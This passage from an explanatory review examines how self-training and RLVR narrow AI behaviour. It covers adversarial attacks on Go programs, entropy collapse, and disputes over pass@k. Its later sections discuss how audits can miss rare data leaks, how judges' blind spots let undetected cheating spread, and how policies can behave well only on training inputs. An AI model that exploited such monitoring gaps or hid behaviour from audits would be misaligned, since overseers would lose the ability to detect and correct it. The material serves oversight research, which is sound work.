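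Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. For each, they trained new attackers against the defended program. These are the attackers' win rates when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move:

| Defense | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting some self-play games from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
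| Replacing the network with a vision transformer, a different design | 78% |

KataGo can play at a superhuman level with a far smaller search than that. Its December 2023 network does so when it searches only 64 positions per move.

With the nine-round defense, the program lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had already met. New attackers beat it by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A human player can defend against these variations about equally easily, but the program's defense against one didn't reliably work against the next. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists such exploits among the flaws of programs trained this way.

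Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging positions that fails for rings. They didn't test this explanation, and a more general weakness of deep learning could also explain their results.

The worst-case theorem doesn't describe KataGo's failure. KataGo loses because it misjudges positions with ring-shaped groups of stones, and it would still misjudge them if it varied its openings. The link to diversity is more indirect. In self-play, the policy determines which positions the network learns from, so a narrow policy may rarely produce the positions that would most improve the network's judgment.

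Training the program against a series of attackers widened its experience and partly protected it. A separately trained attacker beat the final program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096.

Using several programs wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the original attack also worked against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other programs from different developers. A second strategy protects an agent only if the two strategies fail in different situations.

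### A varied team of chess players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a more varied version of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program. It consisted of ten players that shared one network. Nine earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and the tenth was trained only to win. Together, the ten played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

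The team attempted 200 puzzles that chess enthusiasts had collected because computers found them hard. AlphaZero solved 66.0%, and the player that trained only to win solved 68.4%. The team solved 77.6% when a rule picked one player's move using the players' own search results. At least one player found the solution in 84.2% of the puzzles, so the rule missed some correct answers.

Ten players also run ten searches, which could explain some of the gain. To check this, Zahavy and colleagues let the best player run several searches on another set of puzzles. The varied team still solved more puzzles at every team size they tried.

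The benefit depended on the puzzles. On 53 positions that included fortresses, where the weaker side can hold a draw, the selection rule (49.7%) did no better than the player that trained only to win (50.3%).

In full games, the players specialized. The player that trained only to win was the strongest overall but not the best in any single opening. Choosing a player for each opening, based on results from other games with that opening, gave the team a 57% score against AlphaZero, compared with 54% for its strongest player alone.

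Another experiment showed how much the training positions matter. With a smaller training setup, AlphaZero solved 3.6% of the 53 positions. When it could start self-play games from those positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96.2%. After practicing on some of the positions, it solved 88% of others from the same set. But after practicing on one position by the mathematician Roger Penrose, it solved only 12% in a test on another. AlphaZero could learn to handle these positions, but ordinary self-play had rarely led to anything like them.

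This result supports the indirect link between diversity and robustness. The players experienced different games because of the bonus, so a position that was unfamiliar to one could be more familiar to another. Unlike most language-model studies, this one changed diversity deliberately, which makes it better evidence of a causal effect. It doesn't show whether language models would benefit as much.

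### When a second strategy is worth keeping

A narrower model can also be more robust to new situations. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with supervised fine-tuning on summarization and instruction following. Reinforcement learning produced less varied outputs but generalized better to new inputs, especially inputs that differed more from the training data. The two methods differ in more than diversity, so the comparison doesn't show that narrowing caused the better generalization.

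Removing unreliable strategies is often the purpose of training. Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that their first model failed and their later models solved. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model could solve nearly all of them. Random guessing would do as well on one of the four benchmarks, a five-option multiple-choice test, but the other three required open-ended answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving correct answers more reliably, which is what a user who sees only one answer needs.

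Whether an alternative is worth its extra errors depends on how likely the preferred strategy is to stop working. Suppose the preferred strategy succeeds 95% of the time and the alternative 80%, and the alternative would survive any change that disables the preferred one. With a single attempt, the alternative gives a higher average success rate only if:

probability that the preferred strategy has stopped working > 1 − 0.80/0.95 ≈ 16%

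Below that level, every attempt that uses the alternative lowers the average. Splitting attempts between the two never gives the highest average, so with one attempt, splitting makes sense mainly as a hedge when the risk is unknown.

The calculation changes if the agent can make a second attempt and can tell whether the first one succeeded. If errors are independent, using the preferred strategy twice succeeds 99.75% of the time in ordinary conditions, and using each strategy once succeeds 99% of the time. Switching to the alternative for the second attempt therefore lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point, and it still succeeds 80% of the time if the preferred strategy has stopped working. Switching is better overall when the chance of that failure is above about 0.9%.

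These figures overstate the value of an alternative strategy that shares the preferred strategy's weakness, which the ring attack shows can happen. They may understate the value of an alternative when the agent faces an opponent, because an attacker can study a predictable agent and look for conditions in which its usual strategy fails. The worst-case theorem is most relevant in that case, since the change is likely to disrupt the strategy the agent uses most.

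## Does the narrowing stop exploration and further improvement?

A training loop also needs variety to improve. The Price equation implies that selection can raise the average training weight only while attempts differ in weight. Selection and drift use up those differences, so a loop with no source of new variation must eventually stop improving.

### Robertson's limit

Breeders of animals and plants face the same problem. In 1960, the geneticist Alan Robertson calculated how much a breeder can gain in total from the variation present at the start. Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, derive the version for individuals that reproduce by copying themselves, as samples do in a loop that copies perfectly. If selection is weak, drift removes an average of 1/n of the variance each round, and each round's gain is proportional to the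 variance that remains. Adding up all the rounds gives:

total gain = first-round gain × (1 + (1 − 1/n) + (1 − 1/n)² + …) = n × first-round gain

Half of the total arrives within about 0.69n rounds, which is also how long drift takes to halve diversity. For sexual populations with two copies of each gene, the multiplier is twice the effective population size.

If the judge's preferences are so mild that the logarithms of the training weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the first round raises the average by 0.01 standard deviations. With n = 20, the expected total gain is at most 0.2 standard deviations, however long the loop runs.

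With n = 10,000, the formula would give 100 standard deviations, but it no longer applies because selection removes variance much faster than drift does. The final population then consists of copies of one individual from the starting population. Barton and Sachdeva find that, for normally distributed values, this individual is typically only two to three standard deviations above the starting average. Many of the very best individuals disappear by chance in the first few rounds.

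*Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* describes how breeding from only a few extreme individuals speeds up the early response but lowers the total. According to *Long-term Response*, a textbook chapter, Robertson's result implies that keeping half of the population each generation maximizes the long-term gain. With normally distributed scores, keeping the top eighth instead would double the first-generation gain and roughly halve the total. Best-of-8 training involves a similar tradeoff between early and total gains.

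All these limits assume that nothing new appears. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even uniform populations respond to selection after a delay, because mutation creates new variation. Sexual reproduction also produces combinations of favorable genes that no single ancestor had. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites an estimate that breeding one line for high values of a trait and another for low values can separate the two lines by 15 to 30 times the original genetic standard deviation.

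A language model has counterparts of both sources. It writes new text each round instead of copying old attempts, and it can join the opening of one solution to a step from another, so a real training loop can exceed Robertson's limit. But a model that is nearly certain of every next token produces few new attempts or combinations, and the limit applies more closely as the model approaches that state.

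### Performance and entropy

The closest counterpart to Robertson's limit in language models is a curve that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted to training runs:

R = −a × e^H + b

R is performance on test problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 20 and b = 60, for example, performance would be 6 at an entropy of 1, 27 at 0.5 and 40 at zero. Performance would therefore improve more as entropy fell from 1 to 0.5 than as it fell from 0.5 to zero.

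Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain. The fitted curve of performance against entropy reaches its ceiling of b − a at zero entropy, where a and b are fitted constants. A policy with no entropy gives the same response to a prompt every time, so the judge has no better attempt to favor.

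They traced the loss of entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit, which is proportional to the token's advantage. In a softmax policy, a small update lowers entropy by approximately this covariance. If the model already prefers the better of two tokens, training widens the gap and entropy falls. If the rarer token is better, entropy rises until the two are equally likely. The covariance stayed mostly positive in their runs because the likely tokens also tended to be the rewarded ones.

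Later runs passed the ceiling by limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, Cui and colleagues report in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library. One version kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level where it plateaued under ordinary GRPO. With Qwen2.5-32B, this version raised the average score on seven math benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%, but the gain with the 7B model was only two percentage points. The curve therefore predicts where training ends without entropy control, not the most a model can learn.

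The curve also doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement. Entropy fell even in the coin-toss experiments, where the rewards were unrelated to correctness. Keeping entropy high doesn't guarantee progress either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which the policy becomes so random that noise overwhelms the learning signal. In one such run, rigid templates built on "so" and "let" replaced words like "wait" and "perhaps", so high token-level entropy coincided with less varied reasoning.

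### When every attempt earns the same reward

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all K attempts earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. For a success rate c, the probability that a group produces an update is:

1 − c^K − (1 − c)^K

With K = 8, 99% of groups produce an update when the success rate is 50%, 57% when it is 90%, and 8% when it is 99%. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time also produces an update in only 8% of groups.

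The signal depends on how success is spread across problems, as well as on average accuracy. One model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both are 50% accurate. Almost all of the first model's groups contain both successes and failures, but none of the second model's do, so GRPO can't improve the second model. The small model in the ModeBench Python runs came close to this state, because it ended up repeating a single answer on each test problem.

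Losing variety among correct strategies doesn't by itself remove the training signal. A model that always uses equations and makes arithmetic mistakes half the time still produces groups with both right and wrong answers. The danger is on harder problems where equations fail and the model no longer tries anything else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, describe the same cycle as Lochab and colleagues, in which training reinforces a valid alternative less often as it becomes rarer.

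### When improvement reverses

Some runs improve at first and then get worse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming with REINFORCE and a pass/fail reward. In a single long run, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The training problems came from the same distribution throughout, so a change of task didn't cause the drop.

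Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step training periods with several random seeds. At the end of the chain, the 7B model's accuracy averaged 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. Under both methods, accuracy fell about 17 percentage points from its peak within each period. GRPO did better because more of its progress carried over from one period to the next. Stopping REINFORCE soon after its peak and continuing from the best checkpoint raised its final average to 22.2%, though with only three seeds.

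Lin attributes the collapse to a policy that narrows around brittle patterns. Narrowing alone can't explain it, because a policy that concentrated on one reliable way of writing correct programs would keep passing. The updates must also have moved probability from working programs to failing ones. Narrowing could still make the collapse harder to reverse, since GRPO has no training signal when all of a model's attempts fail.

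### The case against expansion

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, using pass@k at large k to measure what a model can solve at all. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models caught up and usually surpassed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem.

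In one run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls because the two measures are sensitive to changes on different problems. Raising the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% adds 40 percentage points to its pass@1 and almost nothing to its pass@256. Lowering the rate on another problem from 1% to 0.1% reduces its pass@1 by less than one point but lowers its pass@256 from 92% to 23%.

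Of 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a range of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't, but failed four that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to most of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its success.

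Lower entropy explained only part of the gap between the trained model and the base model. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly, but it still scored below the base model. Training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k tested, as one would expect if the model needed variation from outside.

The decline does not always occur. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised pass@256 on the easier MATH500 problems from 96.2% to 97.2%, and one of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues compared slightly exceeded the base model on all three problem sets. They leave open whether much longer training could reverse the decline.

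### The overtraining reply

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can learn to solve some new problems even while its pass@256 falls. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the policy. Most RLVR updates are of this kind, which is why pass@256 can fall overall.

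In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

These figures support the claim that the later epochs did more harm than good. But stopping early would have reduced the decline in pass@256 without preventing it. The base model averaged 79.7% on the same benchmarks, and about half of the total decline had happened by epoch 5, when training had already raised pass@1 by about 11 percentage points.

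The argument about saturation is also too strong for very hard problems. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% occasionally produces one success in eight attempts. Estimating its success rate as 1/8 would put its pass@256 at almost 100%, but the true figure is 23%, and reinforcing that rare success could make the problem solvable.

Chen and colleagues then tracked individual problems from three held-out benchmarks. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them. At epoch 2, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but by epoch 20 it solved only 38. By epoch 20, it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

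Some of those gains are noise. Even if training had changed nothing, a second batch of 256 attempts would have solved some problems that the first batch missed, and missed about as many that the first had solved. The base model had solved 61 of the 152 lost problems exactly once. With a success rate near 1 in 256, a repeat batch would miss such a problem 37% of the time, so chance could account for perhaps half of the 38 gains. By Chen and colleagues' own test, chance is an unlikely explanation for five or more successes. Three of the gains and 32 of the losses met that standard. A second batch from the base model would have measured the noise directly.

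They also tested this by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so they gave each failed attempt a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from its wrong answers.

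This is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects pass@256, but weaker evidence of new abilities. The updates contained no correct solutions to learn from. Many of the problems weren't beyond the base model either, since a model with a pass@256 of 90% on a problem still fails eight attempts in a row 93% of the time. The gain may have come from giving more probability to solutions the model could already write.

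### What remains disputed

Newer results haven't settled the question, partly because researchers interpret the same evidence differently. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model across 13 checkpoints on grade-school math. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Yue and colleagues treat falling pass@256 as evidence against new abilities, while Bangera and Gupta treat the high and rising pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge.

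They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, which suggests that training didn't improve how the model represents mistakes. This is more direct evidence than pass@256, but it comes from only one small model, tested on problems it could nearly always solve with enough attempts.

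*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes that the answer depends on how familiar the task is. RLVR often changes a model so little that a linear approximation around the base model describes the result well. The paper argues that long training on unfamiliar tasks, where the base model struggles, can change the model beyond what this approximation describes and let it solve more problems. Both findings could be right, because Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above had 450 steps and used a kind of problem that the base model could often solve.

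The dispute is partly about what counts as new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside exploration, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model's distribution already contains. Suppose a problem requires three independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 5% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 8,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 3%. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model solves the whole problem 12.5% of the time, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. The model can now reliably solve the problem within 256 attempts, which it rarely did before, even though it has learned no new step.

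*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of training, which moves from easier to harder problems, can teach a model to solve problems its base model can't. This works only if the model still tries each of the three steps when it reaches the harder problem. If earlier rounds had reduced the probability of one step from 5% to 0.01%, the model would succeed on average once in 10,000 attempts, even if it always got the other two steps right. A group of eight attempts would then almost never contain a success to learn from.

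## Does it make the agent harder to oversee?

Losing behavioral diversity could make an AI agent easier or harder to oversee. Overseeing an agent means keeping track of what it does and correcting it when it misbehaves. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) divides this work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterward.

### The case that narrowing helps

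An agent with fewer strategies is easier to describe and test. Suppose auditors read 300 randomly chosen attempts before release. If the agent uses 1,000 strategies equally often, about 74% of its later attempts will use a strategy the auditors never saw (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If it instead uses one strategy 99% of the time and ten others 0.1% of the time each, the figure is 0.7%. The auditors can then study the main strategy closely and compare it with written rules, such as a company's policy on handling customer data.

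The narrow agent is also easier to monitor in use. If a monitor sends a person every attempt that departs from the main strategy, that person would review only 1% of the narrow agent's attempts. This doesn't work for the agent with 1,000 equally common strategies, because it has no main strategy.

This argument holds only if the surviving strategy is acceptable and the agent behaves the same way in use as in the audit. If the strategy has a flaw, auditors are more likely to find it, but the flaw affects nearly every attempt.

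Broad measurements of oversight don't establish whether losing behavioral diversity makes an agent harder to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening. The report's abstract doesn't attribute this to self-training or any other cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reinforcement learning and model-generated data to models having more control over their written reasoning, an imperfect sign that they are harder to monitor, but it doesn't isolate any effect of losing strategies.

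### Behaviors too rare for an audit to find

A clean audit doesn't show that a behavior is absent. If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of attempts, N independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean audit leaves plausible:

upper limit on the rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, a clean audit of 3,000 attempts rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000.

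Suppose an agent leaks private data in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and the judge passes those attempts half as often as others. The rate then halves each round. The last column below gives the expected number of leaks in a million attempts after release, assuming that the developer cancels the release if the audit finds even one leak:

| Rounds | Leak rate | Chance that 3,000 attempts reveal a leak | Attempts needed for a 95% chance | Expected leaks after release |
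|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 78% | 6,000 | 112 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 53% | 12,000 | 118 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 31% | 24,000 | 86 |
| 5 | 1 in 32,000 | 9% | 96,000 | 28 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024,000 | 0.3% | 3.1 million | 1 |

Expected leaks more than double over the first two rounds, because the audit's chance of missing the behavior rises faster than the behavior's rate falls. They then decline, and by round 10 they are far below their starting level, even though the audit almost never finds the behavior. For an audit of N attempts, expected leaks are highest when the behavior's rate is about 1/N.

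Making a behavior much rarer than tests can detect is therefore usually an improvement. The main exceptions are behaviors that would be disastrous even if they happened only once, and behaviors that training has suppressed but not erased, which later training or unusual prompts could bring back.

The rule of three also assumes independent attempts. Suppose the agent leaks data half the time on one prompt in 500 and never on the others, so the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. An audit that makes 30 attempts at each of 100 prompts has an 18% chance of including a prompt that triggers the leak. If the audit tries 3,000 different prompts once each, the chance of seeing a leak is again 95%.

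Auditors can partly overcome the limit by testing checkpoints saved before the selection, when the behavior was still common enough to find. They would then know what to look for in the released model.

This harm has been only partly demonstrated. The arithmetic is certain, and experiments have shown that selection can make behaviors rarer, but they did not track a harmful behavior to the point where a realistic audit could no longer find it.

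### What the judge misses

A judge can select only against what it detects. In the leak example, suppose the judge detects 90% of the leaks at the start, and selection halves the rate of only those leaks each round. The judge treats the other 10% as ordinary attempts, so their rate stays the same.

After ten rounds, the judge detects about a thousandth as many leaks as before, but the true leak rate has fallen only tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000. About 99% of the remaining leaks are the kind the judge misses. A developer who used the same judge to measure progress would overestimate the improvement by a factor of about 100.

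The agent in this example still improves. The agent would get worse if the missed behavior also helped attempts pass, as in the earlier example of undetected cheating. This enrichment follows from the selection equation and needs only a consistent blind spot in the judge. The equation does not determine how large such blind spots are in real judges, and their size will differ between judges.

### Policies that differ outside training

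No judge can evaluate what the agent would do on inputs that training doesn't contain. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which this matters. They put the label A or B in front of each question in a multiple-choice set, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model responded as each character about half the time.

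Next they ran reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Training on B had the opposite effect. The drop to zero also occurred in every run with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

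The narrowing also removed a warning sign. Before reinforcement learning, an auditor who tested only questions labeled A would have seen Bob's refusals in about half of the responses. Afterward, the same test would not have revealed that the model would refuse everything labeled B.

In a larger version, the researchers planted 20 policies, each answering questions under three of six labels. Training on three labels selected the one policy that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other three fell to zero.

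In these experiments the judge had a reason to prefer the winner, because refusals earned no reward. Oversight is harder when two policies do equally well in training and differ only elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which training changes only how often each policy appears. They prove that when two policies tie for the best score and some other policy scores worse, the more common of the two keeps gaining on the other. This is the same amplification that favors equations over tables on the farm problem, so the earlier calculation carries over:

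| Policy | Share at the start | Share when 5% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in training | 50% | 5% |
| Behaves well only on training inputs | 30% | 70% |
| Behaves well everywhere | 20% | 25% |

Auditors who test only inputs like those in training can't distinguish the last two policies, however many attempts they sample, because the rule of three applies only to the kind of input they sampled.

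In one experiment close to this case, researchers labeled questions with years and fine-tuned a model on examples from three policies in a ratio of 80:15:5. The policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. The second and third do equally well on 2025 questions, but only the third can handle 2026. Training on the 2025 questions then raised the second policy's share to 81%. If training had only removed the first policy and kept the 15:5 ratio between the others, the second's share would have been 75%. The difference is weak evidence of amplification, since the fine-tuned model may not have matched the 80:15:5 ratio exactly.

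Further training on questions labeled 2026 then raised the third policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero throughout because none of the planted policies answered them.

Researchers have shown selection among conditional policies in models they built for the purpose, with explicit labels on every question. It remains conjecture that ordinary pretrained models contain competing policies of this kind. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to resemble their examples closely.

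### Checks that need disagreement

Developers can look for errors by asking a model the same question several times. Self-consistency takes a majority vote among the answers, and developers often use the winning answer's share as a measure of confidence. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares, which is zero when every answer means the same thing. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, both measures therefore indicate full confidence.

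Losing strategies doesn't necessarily break these checks, because a model that uses only equations can still make different arithmetic mistakes on different attempts. But agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, because three attempts with the same method can all share one flaw. If equations, the supposition and the table all lead to eight cows, a flaw in any one method is unlikely to explain the result.

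The ModeBench runs on the Python task are an extreme case, in which a check that compared the text of the answers would have been useless throughout. Before training, it would have flagged nearly every problem, causing unnecessary reviews. Once Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated a single, usually wrong answer on each problem, the check would have flagged nothing and let errors through.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B's confidence before and after RLVR. GRPO training raised the average from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but a measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. Confidence varied much less between answers, so it gives a monitor less information. The experiment didn't test self-consistency or semantic entropy.

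The best data on semantic grouping come from models trained in other ways. Mingyi Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. A check based on disagreement can't distinguish right from wrong answers across the questions where all ten answers fall into one group, because it gives all those questions the same score.

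The size of the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. A Llama model that went through both DPO and RLVR gave ten matching answers on only one of the 200 questions (0.5%). Liu attributes the loss mainly to DPO, based on another model whose count rose from three questions (1.5%) after fine-tuning to eight (4.0%) after DPO. The length limit on answers also matters. In a smaller test with 50 questions, raising it from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%.

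High agreement among a model's answers can be nearly worthless as a sign of correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs with 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. Agreement was a better sign of correctness for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was wrong in 42% of all cases but only 28% of those with high agreement. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) also reports that agreement does not track correctness in agents.

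Ding notes that post-training may have concentrated GPT-4.1's answers but doesn't identify the cause. It is therefore well established that these checks are weak, but only partly shown that self-training makes them worse. A direct test would sample a model's answers to the same problems before and after RLVR and compare how well disagreement among the answers separates right ones from wrong ones. Training can also remove written expressions of doubt, which would deprive a monitor of another warning sign.

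### When agent and judge make the same mistakes

When the judge is a language model, its blind spots may overlap with the agent's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

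On questions with four options, two models that are each right 70% of the time would agree by chance on 52% of answers, with both right on 49% and both picking the same wrong option on 3%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' written answers without a reference solution. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects quality, since accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate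 on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

In a comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with even more overlap between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which made the panel about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averages of equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

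effective number of judges = K / (1 + (K − 1) × correlation)

Here K is the number of judges. At a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five.

Switching to a different kind of judge may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language-model judges and two decision models, including with the vendors' more advanced versions. Possible explanations include similar training data and unclear scoring rules, but the experiments couldn't distinguish between them.

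Shared errors also limit what an agent can learn from its judge. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more when the two models' initial mistakes were less alike. This correlation remained but was much weaker after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

This evidence shows that models share errors, but not that a self-training loop makes an agent's errors more like its judge's. That is conjecture, though selection gives a reason to expect it, since the judge removes mistakes it recognizes and keeps those it would make itself. The concern doesn't apply in the same way to a program that checks answers, because its errors have other causes.

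Researchers could test the conjecture by measuring, before and after several rounds of training, how similar the agent's mistakes are to the judge's and to those of an equally capable model that took no part in the training. If the agent's mistakes became more like the judge's but not more like the other model's, the loop would be the likely cause.

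## What slows or prevents the loss?

The forces that narrow a policy need different remedies. Larger samples reduce drift but don't change the judge's preferences. Weakening those preferences doesn't reduce policy-gradient amplification, which favors the most common strategy even when all correct answers earn the same reward. A method that only reweights attempts can't restore a strategy that no longer appears among them.

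### More samples and less noise

In the Wright–Fisher model, doubling n halves the loss of diversity per round. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated the effect of group size in RLVR. Their policy chose among 300 responses, including two correct strategies that began equally common. They ran a GRPO-style update 50 times each with group sizes of K = 8, 16 and 32. One strategy became more common than the other at every group size, and the gap was generally larger with smaller groups.

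In 92% of 900 simulated trials with equal and unequal starting shares, at least one strategy fell below an average of one attempt per group within 1,000 updates. The first strategy to do so climbed back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those trials. The threshold is a 12.5% share for a group size of K = 8, but only about 3% for K = 32. The simulation includes amplification, so it doesn't measure drift alone. Larger groups would add substantially to the computation needed for GRPO training, because generating attempts already accounts for much of it.

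Low-variance resampling takes far fewer resources, but it helps only when a developer trains on some of the accepted attempts rather than all of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accepted attempts use tables, and the developer keeps 100. A random choice misses all ten about 35% of the time. Sorting the attempts by strategy and selecting every tenth one always keeps exactly one that uses tables. This method requires a way to recognize strategies, and it doesn't reduce the randomness in generating the original 1,000 attempts.

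### Fresh outside data

Gilestro calculates how much diversity survives when each round adds m samples from an unchanging outside source to the n samples the model generates. The calculation extends the earlier one for drift. Two picks from the new policy may land on the same sample, on two generated samples, or on a pair that includes an outside sample. Over many rounds, expected diversity settles at:

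H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

If each training round combines n samples generated by the model with m samples from an outside source, and m is much smaller than n, the diversity preserved is approximately H* × 2m/(2m + 1), where H* is the pairwise diversity of the outside source. It therefore depends on the number of outside samples rather than their share of the total. One outside sample per round preserves two thirds of the source's diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the model generates 1,000 samples per round or a million. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation, to maintain a population's genetic diversity.

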